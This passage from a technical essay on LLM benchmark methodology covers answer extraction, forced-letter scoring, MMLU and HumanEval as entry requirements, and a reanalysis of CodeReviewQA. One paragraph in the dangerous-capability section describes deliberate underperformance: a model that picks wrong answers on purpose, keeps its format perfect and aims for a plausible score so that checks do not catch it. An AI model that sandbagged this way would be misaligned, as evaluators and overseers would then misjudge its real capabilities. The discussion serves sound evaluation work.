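| Reason step by step | 84.3 | not applicable | 89.7 | 8.2% |
| Reply in a fixed format | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 0.6% |
| Five worked examples | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 0.8% |

All the extraction methods did better when the prompt controlled the format, but this may also make the models' answers worse. On science and mathematics questions, accuracy measured with the extraction model was 47.2% with step-by-step reasoning and 43.6% with a fixed format. Measured with text patterns, it was 44.5% and 43.2%, so poor extraction hid most of the benefit of reasoning.

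A model may not reply with a bare letter even when the prompt asks for one. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 compressed versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Their MMLU prompt included five worked examples and an instruction to output only the final choice. The model started reasoning anyway, and the software often found no valid choice in the reply. After reading some of the replies, they concluded that the model generally knew the answers. They left MMLU out of the overall score but don't report how many replies were affected.

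Their results contain another sign that this MMLU score was measuring something else. Versions that differed more from the original model tended to score higher on MMLU, with a rank correlation of 0.39, but lower on every other test. Heavy compression may have raised the MMLU score, even while damaging the model, by making it less likely to reason before answering and so making its replies easier to read.

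Extraction models solve some of these problems but introduce others. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 replies whose reasoning supported one option but which ended by choosing another. Human readers treat such replies as having no valid answer, but xFinder-Llama did so for only 1.9% of them. The human readers' rule is debatable, since an examiner might accept the final letter. But xFinder-Llama also did badly on 1,000 replies that argued for several options at once, rejecting only 10.9% of them.

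An extraction model may even answer the question itself. In three further tests, Molfese and colleagues gave xFinder-Llama replies that did not settle on any option. On the MMLU questions, it still named an option in 15% to 59% of cases, depending on the wording. That option was correct about 70% of the time, far above the 25% expected from guessing, so the model under test would have received credit for the extraction model's knowledge.

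### Forcing the model to give a letter

Evaluators can avoid unreadable replies by allowing only letters, which means coverage is always 100%. Letter scoring and forced-letter decoding both do this. Forced-letter decoding blocks every token except the four letters while the model is writing. CodeReviewQA similarly takes a single token as the answer.

However, the format failure may remain. A model that was about to write "Let me divide" is still assigned a letter. If that letter is wrong, the results will show an ordinary wrong answer, just as if the model had been sure of it.

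Forcing the model to choose a letter can make a format problem much harder to notice. Suppose a model can correctly answer 80% of four-option questions in its own words, but on half of all questions it would start its reply with a sentence instead of a letter. If the forced letters on that half are no better than guesses, its accuracy is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 25% = 52.5%, with no invalid replies. A strict program that reads free replies would score it at only 40%, but would also count half the replies as unreadable, which would point to the format problem.

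Molfese and colleagues' results fit this account. Letter scoring agreed well with the models' written answers when the prompt prescribed a format (94.1) but much less well when it did not (74.7). Forcing a letter is therefore fairly safe when the model would have given one anyway.

An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can test for this by adding up those of the four letters before comparing them. A total near 100% means the model was very likely to produce a letter next. If the total is near zero, the comparison uses tokens the model would almost never have produced, and a written reply is better evidence. A high total does not guarantee that the model can match its answer to the right letter, so a control task is still needed.

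### Choosing a format to suit the model

Since no format suits every model, an evaluator might test each one in the format it handles best. Liquid AI, which makes small language models, did this by writing extraction software that allows for the habits of particular models, including its own LFM2 and the competing models Qwen3, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Granite 4.0. According to the company's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), small models often fail tests because they cannot give answers in the expected form.

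This probably gives a better picture of what the models know. But the company knows its own model's habits best, and a competitor's model would score too low if the company missed some of its habits. The scores also measure how the models perform with this software, which someone who downloads a model will not have.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, chose a format for each question. They first compared letter scoring with text scoring on 22 models and found that the better method depended mostly on the benchmark. On MMLU, the models averaged 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with text. On HellaSwag, where the task is to continue a passage, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% with text.

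They then trained a small classifier to pick a method for each question. Training it on human judgments of which questions read naturally as sentences to complete usually lowered scores, including by 17 points on OpenBookQA. Scores rose on some benchmarks when they instead trained it on which method had worked better for the model on training questions. The table compares this classifier with using the better single method for the whole benchmark.

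| Benchmark | Average change (points) | Models that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | +7.4 | 21 of 22 |
| WinoGrande | +7.0 | 21 of 22 |
| HellaSwag | +5.7 | 21 of 22 |
| MMLU | −1.2 | 3 of 22 |
| SocialIQA (not used in training) | +0.1 | 16 of 22 |

These gains may arise because the classifier's input includes the position of the correct answer, rather than because it chooses a better format. The classifier could use that position to pick whichever method happens to be right. For example, a model might always answer A on a test with two options, such as WinoGrande. Letter scoring is then right whenever the answer is A, so the classifier can choose letters for those questions and text for the rest. If text scoring is right 53% of the time, the combined accuracy is about 76%, although the model has shown almost no understanding. Qwen3-0.6B scored at most 52.9% on WinoGrande with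 a single method and 81.2% with the classifier.

The near-zero gain on SocialIQA also suggests that the classifier had learned patterns in particular benchmarks. A fairer test would not give the classifier the answer. Until someone runs that test, the comparison between letters and text is more useful than the improved scores, because an evaluator can use separate questions to choose one method for the whole benchmark and then report the results of both methods.

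### Grading free answers by matching

Another option is to remove the answer choices and have the model reply in its own words. A program or a second language model then compares the reply with a reference answer. The model no longer needs to handle answer letters, and it cannot find the answer by eliminating bad options. The grader's task is fairly easy because it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. Removing the choices works only for questions with one specific answer, which rules out questions like "Which of the following is a mammal?" that make no sense without the list.

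A simple matching rule may still reject a correct answer, such as "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". Yang and Hou collected 164 MATH answers that their matching rules had not accepted and gave them to three language models, GPT-5.6-sol, GLM-5.2 and LongCat-2.0. All three judged 118 of the answers correct.

Restoring those answers reversed the ranking of the two groups of models. At the 2,048-token limit, DeepSeek rose from 75.0% to 92.7%, while Qwen rose from 82.9% to 85.8%. An evaluator who relied on the matching rules would have concluded that Qwen was better at these problems.

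Yang and Hou warn that the check did not cover the two groups equally. The judges saw all 70 of DeepSeek's rejected replies that had not been cut off, but only 24 of Qwen's 28. Even if the other four were all correct, Qwen would gain less than a point, so those replies cannot explain the reversal. A more serious limitation is that nobody rechecked the answers the rules had accepted, some of which may be wrong.

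The judges may also make the same mistakes. They graded all 100 control answers correctly, but the rules could already classify those answers. Among the disputed answers, Yang and Hou counted 118 as correct when they required all three judges to agree, and 134 when they required two. No person graded the answers independently, so we don't know which count is more accurate.

Free answers may also test something different from multiple choice. Rosenthal and colleagues found that rankings from multiple-choice questions about images correlated only weakly with rankings from open-ended ones. The way free answers are matched to reference answers could explain some of that difference, but some probably comes from the help that a list of options provides.

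### Spurious failures in dangerous-capability tests

Safety evaluators call a failure spurious if it comes from something incidental and fixable, such as a broken tool or a misread reply. These failures matter because they can make a dangerous model look harmless. *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, by Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen of the UK AI Security Institute, notes that multiple-choice answers are easy to score automatically, but that other methods can give a much more complete picture.

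Preparing the model before the test can reduce spurious failures. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, recommends giving the model suitable tools and at least basic training in following instructions and using tools. It describes its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", because it had not confirmed by experiment which kinds of failure are easy to fix. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also justifies such preparation as a way to avoid underestimating what models can do.

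Evaluators can also look for spurious failures after running an evaluation. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist published on an online forum, advises them to read transcripts to see how common these failures are, and then fix them. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that a review of 6,390 transcripts found refusals and tool-use faults.

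METR's *Autonomy Evals Guide* warns that evaluators may overestimate a model if they treat real failures as spurious. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, and the evaluator discards 20 of the failures as spurious. The success rate rises from 60% to 75%. If ten of those failures were real, it should have risen only to 67%. Fixing the fault behind a failure and running the task again is safer than discarding the result, because the model then has to show that it can do the task.

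A refusal can look like ignorance if the software counts it as a wrong answer. Molfese and colleagues' readers recorded refusals as a separate kind of invalid reply, but letter scoring would have assigned a letter to each one. The forum checklist recommends giving outside testers a "helpful-only" version of the model, one without the training that makes it refuse. This removes most refusals from the test, so the results are a better measure of what the model can do, though a worse guide to what the public version will do.

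Deliberate underperformance is harder to detect, because a model that chooses wrong answers on purpose can still format them perfectly. It would pass every check on extraction and output length, and could also answer the control questions correctly. A score far below the guessing floor would be suspicious, since a model has to recognise right answers to avoid them consistently. But a model could also aim for 25%, or any other score below its real ability.

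A model can score below chance because of an error in how its answers are read. Qwen3-14B scored 21.10%, and random guessing on 1,000 four-option questions would produce a score that low less than 1% of the time. The score was this low because the software looked for the answer letter in the wrong place.

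## Using MMLU and HumanEval scores as entry requirements

Running control tasks and checking the software for dozens of models takes a lot of work, so a benchmark designer may prefer to use existing scores. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) lists the benchmarks that seven AI developers cited in their release notes and technical documents, including MMLU and HumanEval.

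Designers hope a good MMLU score shows that a model can take a multiple-choice test and has general knowledge, and that a good HumanEval score shows it can handle code. *CodeReviewQA* includes both tests in its entry requirements.

### High and low MMLU scores

In the earlier formula for accuracy, k stood for knowledge and f for format skill. With four options, kf equals (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75. Since k cannot be more than 1, f must be at least that large:

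f ≥ (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

An MMLU score of 85% implies that f is at least 0.80, while a score of 60% implies only that it is at least 0.47. A high score is good evidence of format skill in the set-up that produced it. The bound is somewhat too high for a model that can rule out wrong options before guessing, because it scores higher with the same kf.

At an MMLU score of 30%, the lower bound on f is 0.07, so f could be almost anything. The entry requirement was meant to resolve the ambiguity of a low score on the new benchmark, but a low MMLU score has the same ambiguity.

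MMLU also can't show that a model handles the format almost perfectly, because the model would have to score 96.25% to establish that f is at least 0.95. A control task like Colors makes this much easier to establish.

Small differences in format skill can decide whether a weak model passes. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a 14-billion-parameter model early in training, one of which was also trained to predict an extra token ahead. That version scored 41.1% on the usual lettered MMLU, and the other scored 37.5%. With text scoring, the two were almost equal, at 38.3% and 38.7%. The extra-token training had probably improved the model's handling of letters more than its knowledge. A cut-off of 40% on the lettered test would admit only the version with that training.

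### What the MMLU total measures

*What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* is an audit based on the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to all 14,042 questions in the MMLU test set. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. The chance that model j answers question i correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))

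where θⱼ is the model's ability, bᵢ is the question's difficulty, and aᵢ describes how sharply the question separates stronger from weaker models.

The audit then estimates two abilities for each model, one from the 3,153 questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and one from the other 10,889. The two abilities are statistically distinguishable, but their correlation is 0.965, so a model that is strong in one is nearly always strong in the other.

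The audit's main conclusion is that the MMLU total mostly measures recall of facts, not reasoning. About 78% of the questions are outside STEM, which supports this to the extent that those questions test recall. The audit also finds that named people, places and organisations make STEM questions harder but have no such effect elsewhere. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the nine wording features the audit examines explain less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. The STEM label is also a rough guide to reasoning, since college biology requires a lot of recall, while formal logic requires very little even though MMLU places it outside STEM.

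Choosing models by total score excludes some of the best models for STEM. Of the 50 models with the highest total scores, only 39 are among the 50 best on STEM questions, so 22% of the top STEM models are missed. When the audit replaced STEM with random groups of whole subjects, the average share missed was also about 22%. The misses seem to come from judging models on a small part of the test, and would probably be similar for other subjects.

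The audit's results on answer options may matter more for a format check. Eight features of the options predict about 7% of the variation in difficulty, roughly twice as much as the nine features of the questions. A question tends to be easier when the right option resembles the question more than the wrong options do. A model might gain some points by choosing the option most like the question, without knowing the subject.

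Models with the same total score may also have answered different questions correctly. Mixtral models did noticeably better or worse than Llama models of similar ability on 43% of the questions.

### Faulty, memorised and practised questions

Some MMLU questions have wrong or unclear answers. Annotators in an earlier project rechecked 5,984 of the questions in the audit and flagged 374 (6.25%). A model that knew all the material but missed every flagged question would score about 94%, below the 96.25% needed to show that f is at least 0.95.

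Models may also have seen the questions during training, because MMLU has been public since 2020 and HumanEval since 2021. Chen and colleagues wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to many existing problems. But they published their problems and solutions online, where later models could learn from them.

Memorisation can undermine an MMLU score as evidence of general knowledge without undermining it as evidence of format skill. A model that has memorised the wording of the correct option still has to find the matching letter, so its score remains evidence of format skill. If the model has memorised only the letter, its score is evidence of neither. Reordering the options would reveal this second kind of memorisation.

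The audit includes a partial test for memorisation. It estimated the difficulty of each question separately for 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama 2, and for 606 recent ones. The two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.83, where measurement error limited the maximum to about 0.97. Mostly the same questions were hard for both groups, so recent models had probably not memorised a small set of formerly hard questions. The test cannot rule out memorisation spread evenly across all the questions, because that would hardly have changed their order of difficulty.

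Training a model on multiple-choice questions from outside MMLU may give it a real skill at answering them, but possibly only in one layout. The 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model did well on MMLU when the options were labeled with letters and poorly when they were labeled with numbers, so its usual score would have been a bad entry requirement for a benchmark with numbered options.

### How HumanEval scores work

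HumanEval scores depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model solves a problem at pass@k if at least one of k programs passes all the tests. Evaluators usually generate a larger number of programs, n, and count how many pass, c. They then calculate

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. The fraction is the chance that all k chosen programs fail.

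Suppose a model writes ten programs for one problem and three pass. Its pass@1 is 1 − 7/10 = 30%. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten programs, and 21 of those choices contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%. If all ten programs fail on a second problem, the average over the two problems is 15% for pass@1 and 45.8% for pass@5.

Chen and colleagues show that a simpler formula gives a biased estimate, so they use the longer one with 200 programs per problem. The simpler formula treats 30% as the model's true success rate, which gives 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83.2% for the first problem.

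Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100. The best sampling temperature, which controls how varied the programs are, also depended on the number of attempts. For a 679-million-parameter version of Codex, it was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100. A designer who collects published scores therefore has to check that they all use the same number of attempts and similar settings.

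A low HumanEval score can also come from a format failure. Chen and colleagues cut off each reply when the model began a new function, because models tend to keep writing after they have finished the requested one. A correct solution that put a helper function after the main one would lose the helper and crash. A function that used a mathematics library without importing it would also crash.

BigCodeBench, a later benchmark whose tasks use many software libraries, reports a calibrated score to deal with this second problem. Before running the tests, the evaluator adds setup lines that the model left out, such as imports. The difference between the ordinary and calibrated scores estimates how much omitting those lines lowered the model's score.

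Training for a particular kind of task can raise a model's score considerably. When Chen and colleagues gave Codex further training on correct standalone functions, its pass@1 rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. In the experiment by Kojic and colleagues, the extra practice raised HumanEval from 20.7% to 31.1% but left MBPP at 36.8%, so a designer who used MBPP would have seen no improvement in coding.

### Writing code and reading it

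HumanEval tests whether a model can write a function using any approach, but a model that reviews code has to follow a program somebody else wrote. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability to follow existing code with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. In output prediction, the model sees a function and an input and has to give the result. In input prediction, it sees the function and a result and has to find an input that produces that result.

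One function removes any letters "a" from the end of a text, then any letters "e". Given "xxxxaaee", the first step removes nothing because the text ends in "e", and the second removes both "e"s, so the function returns "xxxxaa". GPT-4 answered "xxxx", as if the steps ran in the opposite order.

Some models with high HumanEval scores did no better on these tasks than models with much lower scores. WizardCoder 34B is Code Llama 34B trained further on data from stronger models.

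| Model | HumanEval | Output prediction | Input prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama 34B | 53.7% | 41.1% | 46.5% |
| WizardCoder 34B | 73.2% | 41.2% | 42.8% |

Phi-1, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat most of the larger models on HumanEval but had the lowest scores in the comparison on both CRUXEval tasks, at 23.3% and 13.9%. Gu and colleagues took the HumanEval scores from other publications, so some differences may come from the settings, but the settings alone are unlikely to explain a gain of almost 20 points.

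Base models with higher HumanEval scores also tended to score higher on CRUXEval. Meeting a HumanEval requirement is therefore some evidence that a base model can read code. It is much weaker evidence for a model with further training on tasks like those in HumanEval.

CRUXEval also has format problems. Without worked examples, many models gave answers that the software could not easily parse. Gu and colleagues also trained copies of Code Llama 34B on statements that put the function call either before or after its result. On input prediction, a copy trained on the test's layout was almost 10 points more accurate than one trained on the opposite layout.

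Later models did much better on CRUXEval, partly because developers trained for this skill. GPT-4 had scored 63.4% on output prediction, or 81.9% when it reasoned step by step. The base version of Ling-Coder-Lite, a small open model, reached 61.3%, which *Every Sample Matters* (2025) attributes to training data designed around predicting what code does. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports 85.0% for Meta's Code World Model. It correctly predicted the outputs of HumanEval programs 91.4% of the time.

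This training does not necessarily help with other programming work. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment from the development of Code World Model, in which an 8-billion-parameter model learned from step-by-step records of Python programs running. Its score on CRUXEval output prediction rose from 44.6% to 73.9%, but its score on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix real software problems, went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Replacing HumanEval with CRUXEval would therefore give designers a better test of reading short programs, but not a general test of programming.

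The same 2026 benchmark tests newer models on 400 cases from longer Python and C++ programs. Models predict the output for one input that leads to a short run and another that leads to a long one. They also predict the values of certain variables partway through a loop. The table counts missing replies as wrong.

| Model | Reasoning | Output, short run | Output, long run | Values inside a loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
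| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Off | 46.2% | 32.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | High | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | Off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | High | 82.0% | 44.2% | 16.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Off | 12.2% | 13.0% | 0.0% |

Some of the drop in the last column may come from the format, because the model has to give those values as JSON. The long and short runs also differ in more than length, since a new input can change the numbers and the path through the program.

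When a coding score serves as an entry requirement, it matters whether the model earned it with reasoning on. CodeReviewQA's single-token answers leave no room for written reasoning, so a model that had reasoning on for its coding score may read code far less well there.

A designer could instead test code reading in the format of the new benchmark. Zhang and colleagues turned programs from HumanEval and MBPP into 1,684 four-option questions about what the programs output. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct scored 70.1%, while Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 25.9%, about the same as guessing. LLaMA's score is good evidence that it can read short programs and answer with option letters. Mistral's score doesn't show which skill it lacked, so Mistral would still need a control task.

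### Other languages and reviewers' comments

HumanEval covers only Python. Miller and Tang point out that a benchmark limited to Python would not necessarily help someone with coding problems in Java. CodeReviewQA uses nine languages, so a model could meet the HumanEval requirement while knowing little about the other eight.

HumanEval problems also state fully what the program should do. The description of the function that adds 1 to every number in a list includes two examples of the correct result. Code reviewers write for colleagues who can see the same code, and they often leave much more unsaid. In one CodeReviewQA example, a programmer had generated a list of Python versions from a range of numbers. The reviewer preferred to "write these out as literals" and thought the tests could also cover version 3.11. The model has to work out which line "these" refers to, what the new line should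 contain, and that the remark about 3.11 is a request.

CodeReviewQA is designed partly to test whether a model understands such comments, so an entry requirement should not demand that skill. But a model that passes HumanEval may still score low on CodeReviewQA for reasons other than misunderstanding the reviewer, such as unfamiliar programming languages or trouble reading code.

### Choosing a cut-off

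An entry requirement needs to specify a minimum score. CodeReviewQA requires "state-of-the-art results" on tests such as MMLU, which could mean the best score of any model or the best among models of similar size. Under the second reading, a model with 1 billion parameters might qualify with a score of 45%.

Published scores are hard to compare because the test set-up alone can change an MMLU score by more than 50 points, as it did for Qwen3-14B. HumanEval scores also have a large margin of error because the test has only 164 problems. A model with a true success rate of 65% has about a 9% chance of scoring below a 60% cut-off. The full MMLU has 14,042 questions, so scoring 5 points too low by chance is practically impossible.

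The larger problem is that a cut-off can admit models that lack the format skill and exclude models that have it. Suppose a designer requires 60% on MMLU to ensure that models can handle lettered options. Model A has the knowledge to answer 40% of the MMLU questions and always gives the letter that matches its answer. Model B has the knowledge to answer 95% of them but mishandles the format 40% of the time. Both have the knowledge to answer 60% of the questions on the new benchmark.

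| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers on MMLU (k) | 0.40 | 0.95 |
| Format skill (f) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| MMLU score | 55% | 68% |
| Decision | Excluded | Admitted |
| Score on the new benchmark | 70% | 52% |

Model A is wrongly excluded and Model B wrongly passes. The designer would see only Model B's 52% and, because the model met the format requirement, might conclude that it understands much less than it does.

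Moving the cut-off does not solve this. A 70% cut-off would exclude Model B, but also every model with perfect format skill that knows less than 60% of the MMLU answers. A 50% cut-off would admit Model A, but also a model that knows 95% of the answers and mishandles the format almost two thirds of the time.

A strict cut-off also makes it harder to see what the new benchmark measures. Suppose MMLU scores are normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.80 with scores on the new benchmark. The correlation would fall to about 0.63 among the top half of models on MMLU, and to about 0.48 among the top tenth. A designer who tested only the top tenth might conclude that the benchmark measures something quite different from MMLU, even though much of the drop in correlation comes from how the models were selected.

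Excluding weak models can still be useful, as the MMLU audit shows. The audit estimated how much each model's accuracy fell on STEM questions that require longer chains of reasoning. Stronger models seemed to lose more accuracy. The correlation between ability and the size of the drop was 0.77 across all models and 0.40 in the stronger half. Simulated models with no true relationship between the two produced correlations of 0.90 in the full set and 0.12 in the stronger half. Weak models score close to 25% on both easy and hard questions, so their accuracy has little room to fall. Excluding them removed most of the false correlation in the simulation.

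### Which models the requirements still separate in 2026

HumanEval still separates small models well. *Profiling Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) reports scores from 2.4% to 48.8% for six of them. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026) uses the full test to compare Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.27 to 27 billion parameters.

Small models also differ in how well they read code, even at similar sizes, so size alone would be a poor substitute for a test. In *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), three older models with about 7 billion parameters each predicted the outputs of 200 CRUXEval functions. DeepSeek-Coder was correct on 45.5% of them, CodeLlama on 36.5% and Llama 2 on 17.5%.

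Even very small models now score well above chance on MMLU. Qwen3-0.6B reached 41.5% in the comparison with Tajik described earlier, so a cut-off of 40% would exclude few current models. A cut-off of 60% or 70% would still divide small models, but differences in knowledge and format skill are also hardest to tell apart at those scores.

Neither requirement is likely to exclude any frontier model. GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, scored 81.8% on MMLU. GPT-5.6 Sol, no longer OpenAI's newest model, correctly predicted the output of 93% of short runs of programs taken mostly from hard contest problems, so it should have little trouble with HumanEval's short functions. Developers have partly moved to harder tests. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, gives MMLU-Pro as its example of a static benchmark.

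The requirements can still catch mistakes in the evaluation of a large model. If such a model scores 25% on MMLU, the designer should first suspect the prompt template or the extraction rule. The same score from a model with 0.3 billion parameters could easily be genuine.

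## A worked case: how CodeReviewQA screened 72 models

Before a programmer's changes join a software project, a colleague usually reads them and leaves comments, and the programmer revises the code. In *CodeReviewQA*, Hong Yi Lin and colleagues tested how well language models understand these comments and make the revisions. They set three entry requirements and reported that 72 open models met them. They published detailed results for every model, so we can check whether the requirements worked.

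All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current systems. The weaknesses in the requirements could affect newer models too.

### One revision task and three kinds of question

The benchmark contains 900 real review comments from 199 GitHub projects, 100 for each of nine programming languages. Lin and colleagues removed comments that were unclear, that already contained the new code, or that made no sense without information from elsewhere. Two team members independently checked about 3,000 examples and agreed closely, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89. Only 13% of examples passed the selection.

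The model sees a short code snippet and the comment on it. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) notes that some other benchmarks include the whole set of proposed changes and the surrounding code, which is closer to real reviewing. The advantage of a short snippet is that a mistake has fewer possible causes.

In the main task, the model writes the revised code. It earns credit only if its text exactly matches the revision the programmer really made. The model also answers multiple-choice questions about the same comment:

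- **Change type.** Does the comment ask the programmer to only add lines, only delete lines, or modify the code?
- **Location.** Which lines should change? There are four options. In the easy version, the wrong options overlap as little as possible with the right lines, and in the hard version they overlap as much as possible.
- **Solution.** Which of four revisions does the comment ask for? To make the wrong options, a language model replaced one element of the correct revision. The easy version uses the replacements least similar to the original and the hard version the most similar. Lin and colleagues left out this question for the 144 comments that only ask for a deletion.

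Each question after the first reveals the answer to the previous one. The location question states the change type, and the options in the solution question all change the right lines. A mistake on one question therefore does not cause mistakes on the next.

### The entry requirements and the one-letter answers

Each entry requirement was meant to rule out a different explanation for low scores. Models needed state-of-the-art results on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, to rule out trouble with the format. They needed a PPA significantly above 1/N, to rule out problems with the method of reading answers. They also needed good results on coding tests such as HumanEval and MBPP, because a model must be able to read code to follow a comment about it.

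Lin and colleagues give no cut-off for MMLU or HumanEval and list no model's score on either, so readers cannot check those two requirements. They report PPA for every model on every kind of question, but they measured it on the benchmark itself instead of on a control task. A model may therefore also have a low PPA because it doesn't understand the comments.

The prompt asks for only a letter, and the software forces the model to output one as a single token. Lin and colleagues score the questions by invariant accuracy, which makes it very unlikely that a model succeeds by guessing. The options can be ordered in 6 ways for the change type question and 24 ways for each version of the location and solution questions, so a model may have to choose 6 + 4 × 24 = 102 correct letters to get everything right for one comment.

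### Results and the case for memorisation

The table shows the results for five of the models. All scores except those for revision are invariant accuracies.

| Task | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | 25.9% | 30.3% | 46.4% | 48.7% | 50.3% |
| Change type | 78.8% | 77.7% | 74.0% | 79.8% | 68.4% |
| Location, easy | 0.8% | 1.8% | 70.1% | 64.2% | 74.7% |
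| Location, hard | 0.4% | 1.8% | 58.7% | 58.3% | 69.0% |
| Solution, easy | 9.9% | 12.2% | 76.2% | 97.1% | 84.2% |
| Solution, hard | 7.6% | 8.0% | 65.7% | 90.9% | 76.7% |

Llama-3.1-70B had the highest revision score of the 72 models, at 50.3%. Under exact matching, a model gets no credit for a working list of Python versions written with single quotation marks instead of double ones, so the revision scores probably understate how often the models produced acceptable code.

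Lin and colleagues then took the model that was best at revision in each of five size classes and compared its revisions with its answers to the questions. In 75.5% to 99.8% of the cases where these models failed to match the real revision, they also missed at least one question about the same comment. (The text gives the lower figure as 76.5%, but the table has 75.5% for Gemma 2 27B.) Lin and colleagues conclude that the models were already struggling to understand the comment.

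When the models matched the revision, they had still missed at least one question in 49.0% to 99.6% of cases. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, since a model that reproduces the right code without understanding the request may have seen that code in training.

Both conclusions depend on how often a model misses questions in general. The percentages for the largest and smallest of the five models can be converted back to approximate numbers of comments.

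| Model and revision | All questions right | At least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, exact match | 231 | 222 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, no exact match | 105 | 342 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, exact match | 1 | 272 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, no exact match | 1 | 626 |

Llama-3.1-70B matched the revision for 69% of the comments on which it answered every question correctly and for 39% of the others, so its answers are related to its revisions. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B missed at least one question on all but about two of the 900 comments, so we can learn almost nothing from its answers about why a revision failed.

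A missed question is also weak evidence of memorisation, because one wrong letter out of 102 is enough to make a successful revision look memorised. A model that chose each letter correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 102 right for only 36% of comments, so it would appear to have memorised most of its successful revisions. Real errors tend to fall on the same questions, which would make the effect smaller, but it could still account for part of Llama-3.1-70B's 49.0%.

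Memorisation does not explain the effect of model size well either. In a separate test, Lin and colleagues used two of the largest models because large models are the most likely to memorise text. Yet the supposed sign of memorisation was strongest in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the smallest of the five models, and weakest in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest.

That separate test measured how well base models could predict the text of the benchmark. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B correctly predicted 40.3% of five-token sequences in the original examples and 25.1% in the multiple-choice versions. Lin and colleagues conclude that the multiple-choice format reduces the effect of memorisation. But the answer options include arbitrary line numbers and deliberately altered code, which would be hard to predict even for a model that had memorised the original example perfectly.

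### Which models met the symbol-binding requirement

An appendix to *CodeReviewQA* relaxes the PPA requirement so that a model passes if its PPA is "far higher" than 1/N on at least one kind of question. The checks in the rest of this section are a new analysis of the published figures, with no new model runs.

1/N is the lowest possible PPA, and a model that chooses at random scores well above it. The table compares six of the accepted models with both baselines.

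| Model | PPA, change type | PPA, easy location | PPA, easy solution | Invariant accuracy, easy location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same letter | 33.3% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 53.9% | 35.8% | 35.8% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 36.8% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 39.6% | 33.4% | 27.0% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 43.9% | 25.2% | 28.5% | 0.0% |
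| Falcon3-1B | 89.2% | 25.1% | 29.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99.2% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97.1% | 91.7% | 99.6% | 64.2% |

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B should not have passed under any ordinary meaning of "far higher". Its best PPA was 3.4 points above the minimum, and on the location and solution questions it must have chosen every option text nearly equally often, as a model does when it always picks the same letter. The two models below it in the table also had a lower PPA than random choice on all five sets of questions, counting the easy and hard versions separately. Their low scores cannot show whether they understood the comments.

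Another weakness of the rule is that a model can pass on its best result even if it is much less consistent on other questions. Falcon3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B both passed because of a high PPA on change type, but Falcon3-1B was as inconsistent on location as a model that always gives the same letter. Evidently, a model that can match three short, fixed phrases to letters can't necessarily do the same with four lists of line numbers.

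If models instead had to beat random choice on all five sets of questions, 11 of the 72 would fail. This test would still be lenient, since Llama-3.2-3B would pass.

Other format effects can still change the score of a model with a high PPA. Llama-3.1-70B had a PPA of 96.0% on the easy solution questions, but its invariant accuracy on them fell from 84.2% to 59.9% when Lin and colleagues added one worked example to the prompt. The example cannot have removed any knowledge, so the model's score depended heavily on the form of the prompt.

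### Right answers without reading the comment

The change-type questions have the opposite problem, because a model can do well on them without understanding the comments. Of the 900 comments, 721 call for modifying code, 144 for deleting it and 35 for adding to it. A model that always chose the text "modify the code" would have a PPA of 100% and an invariant accuracy of 80.1%.

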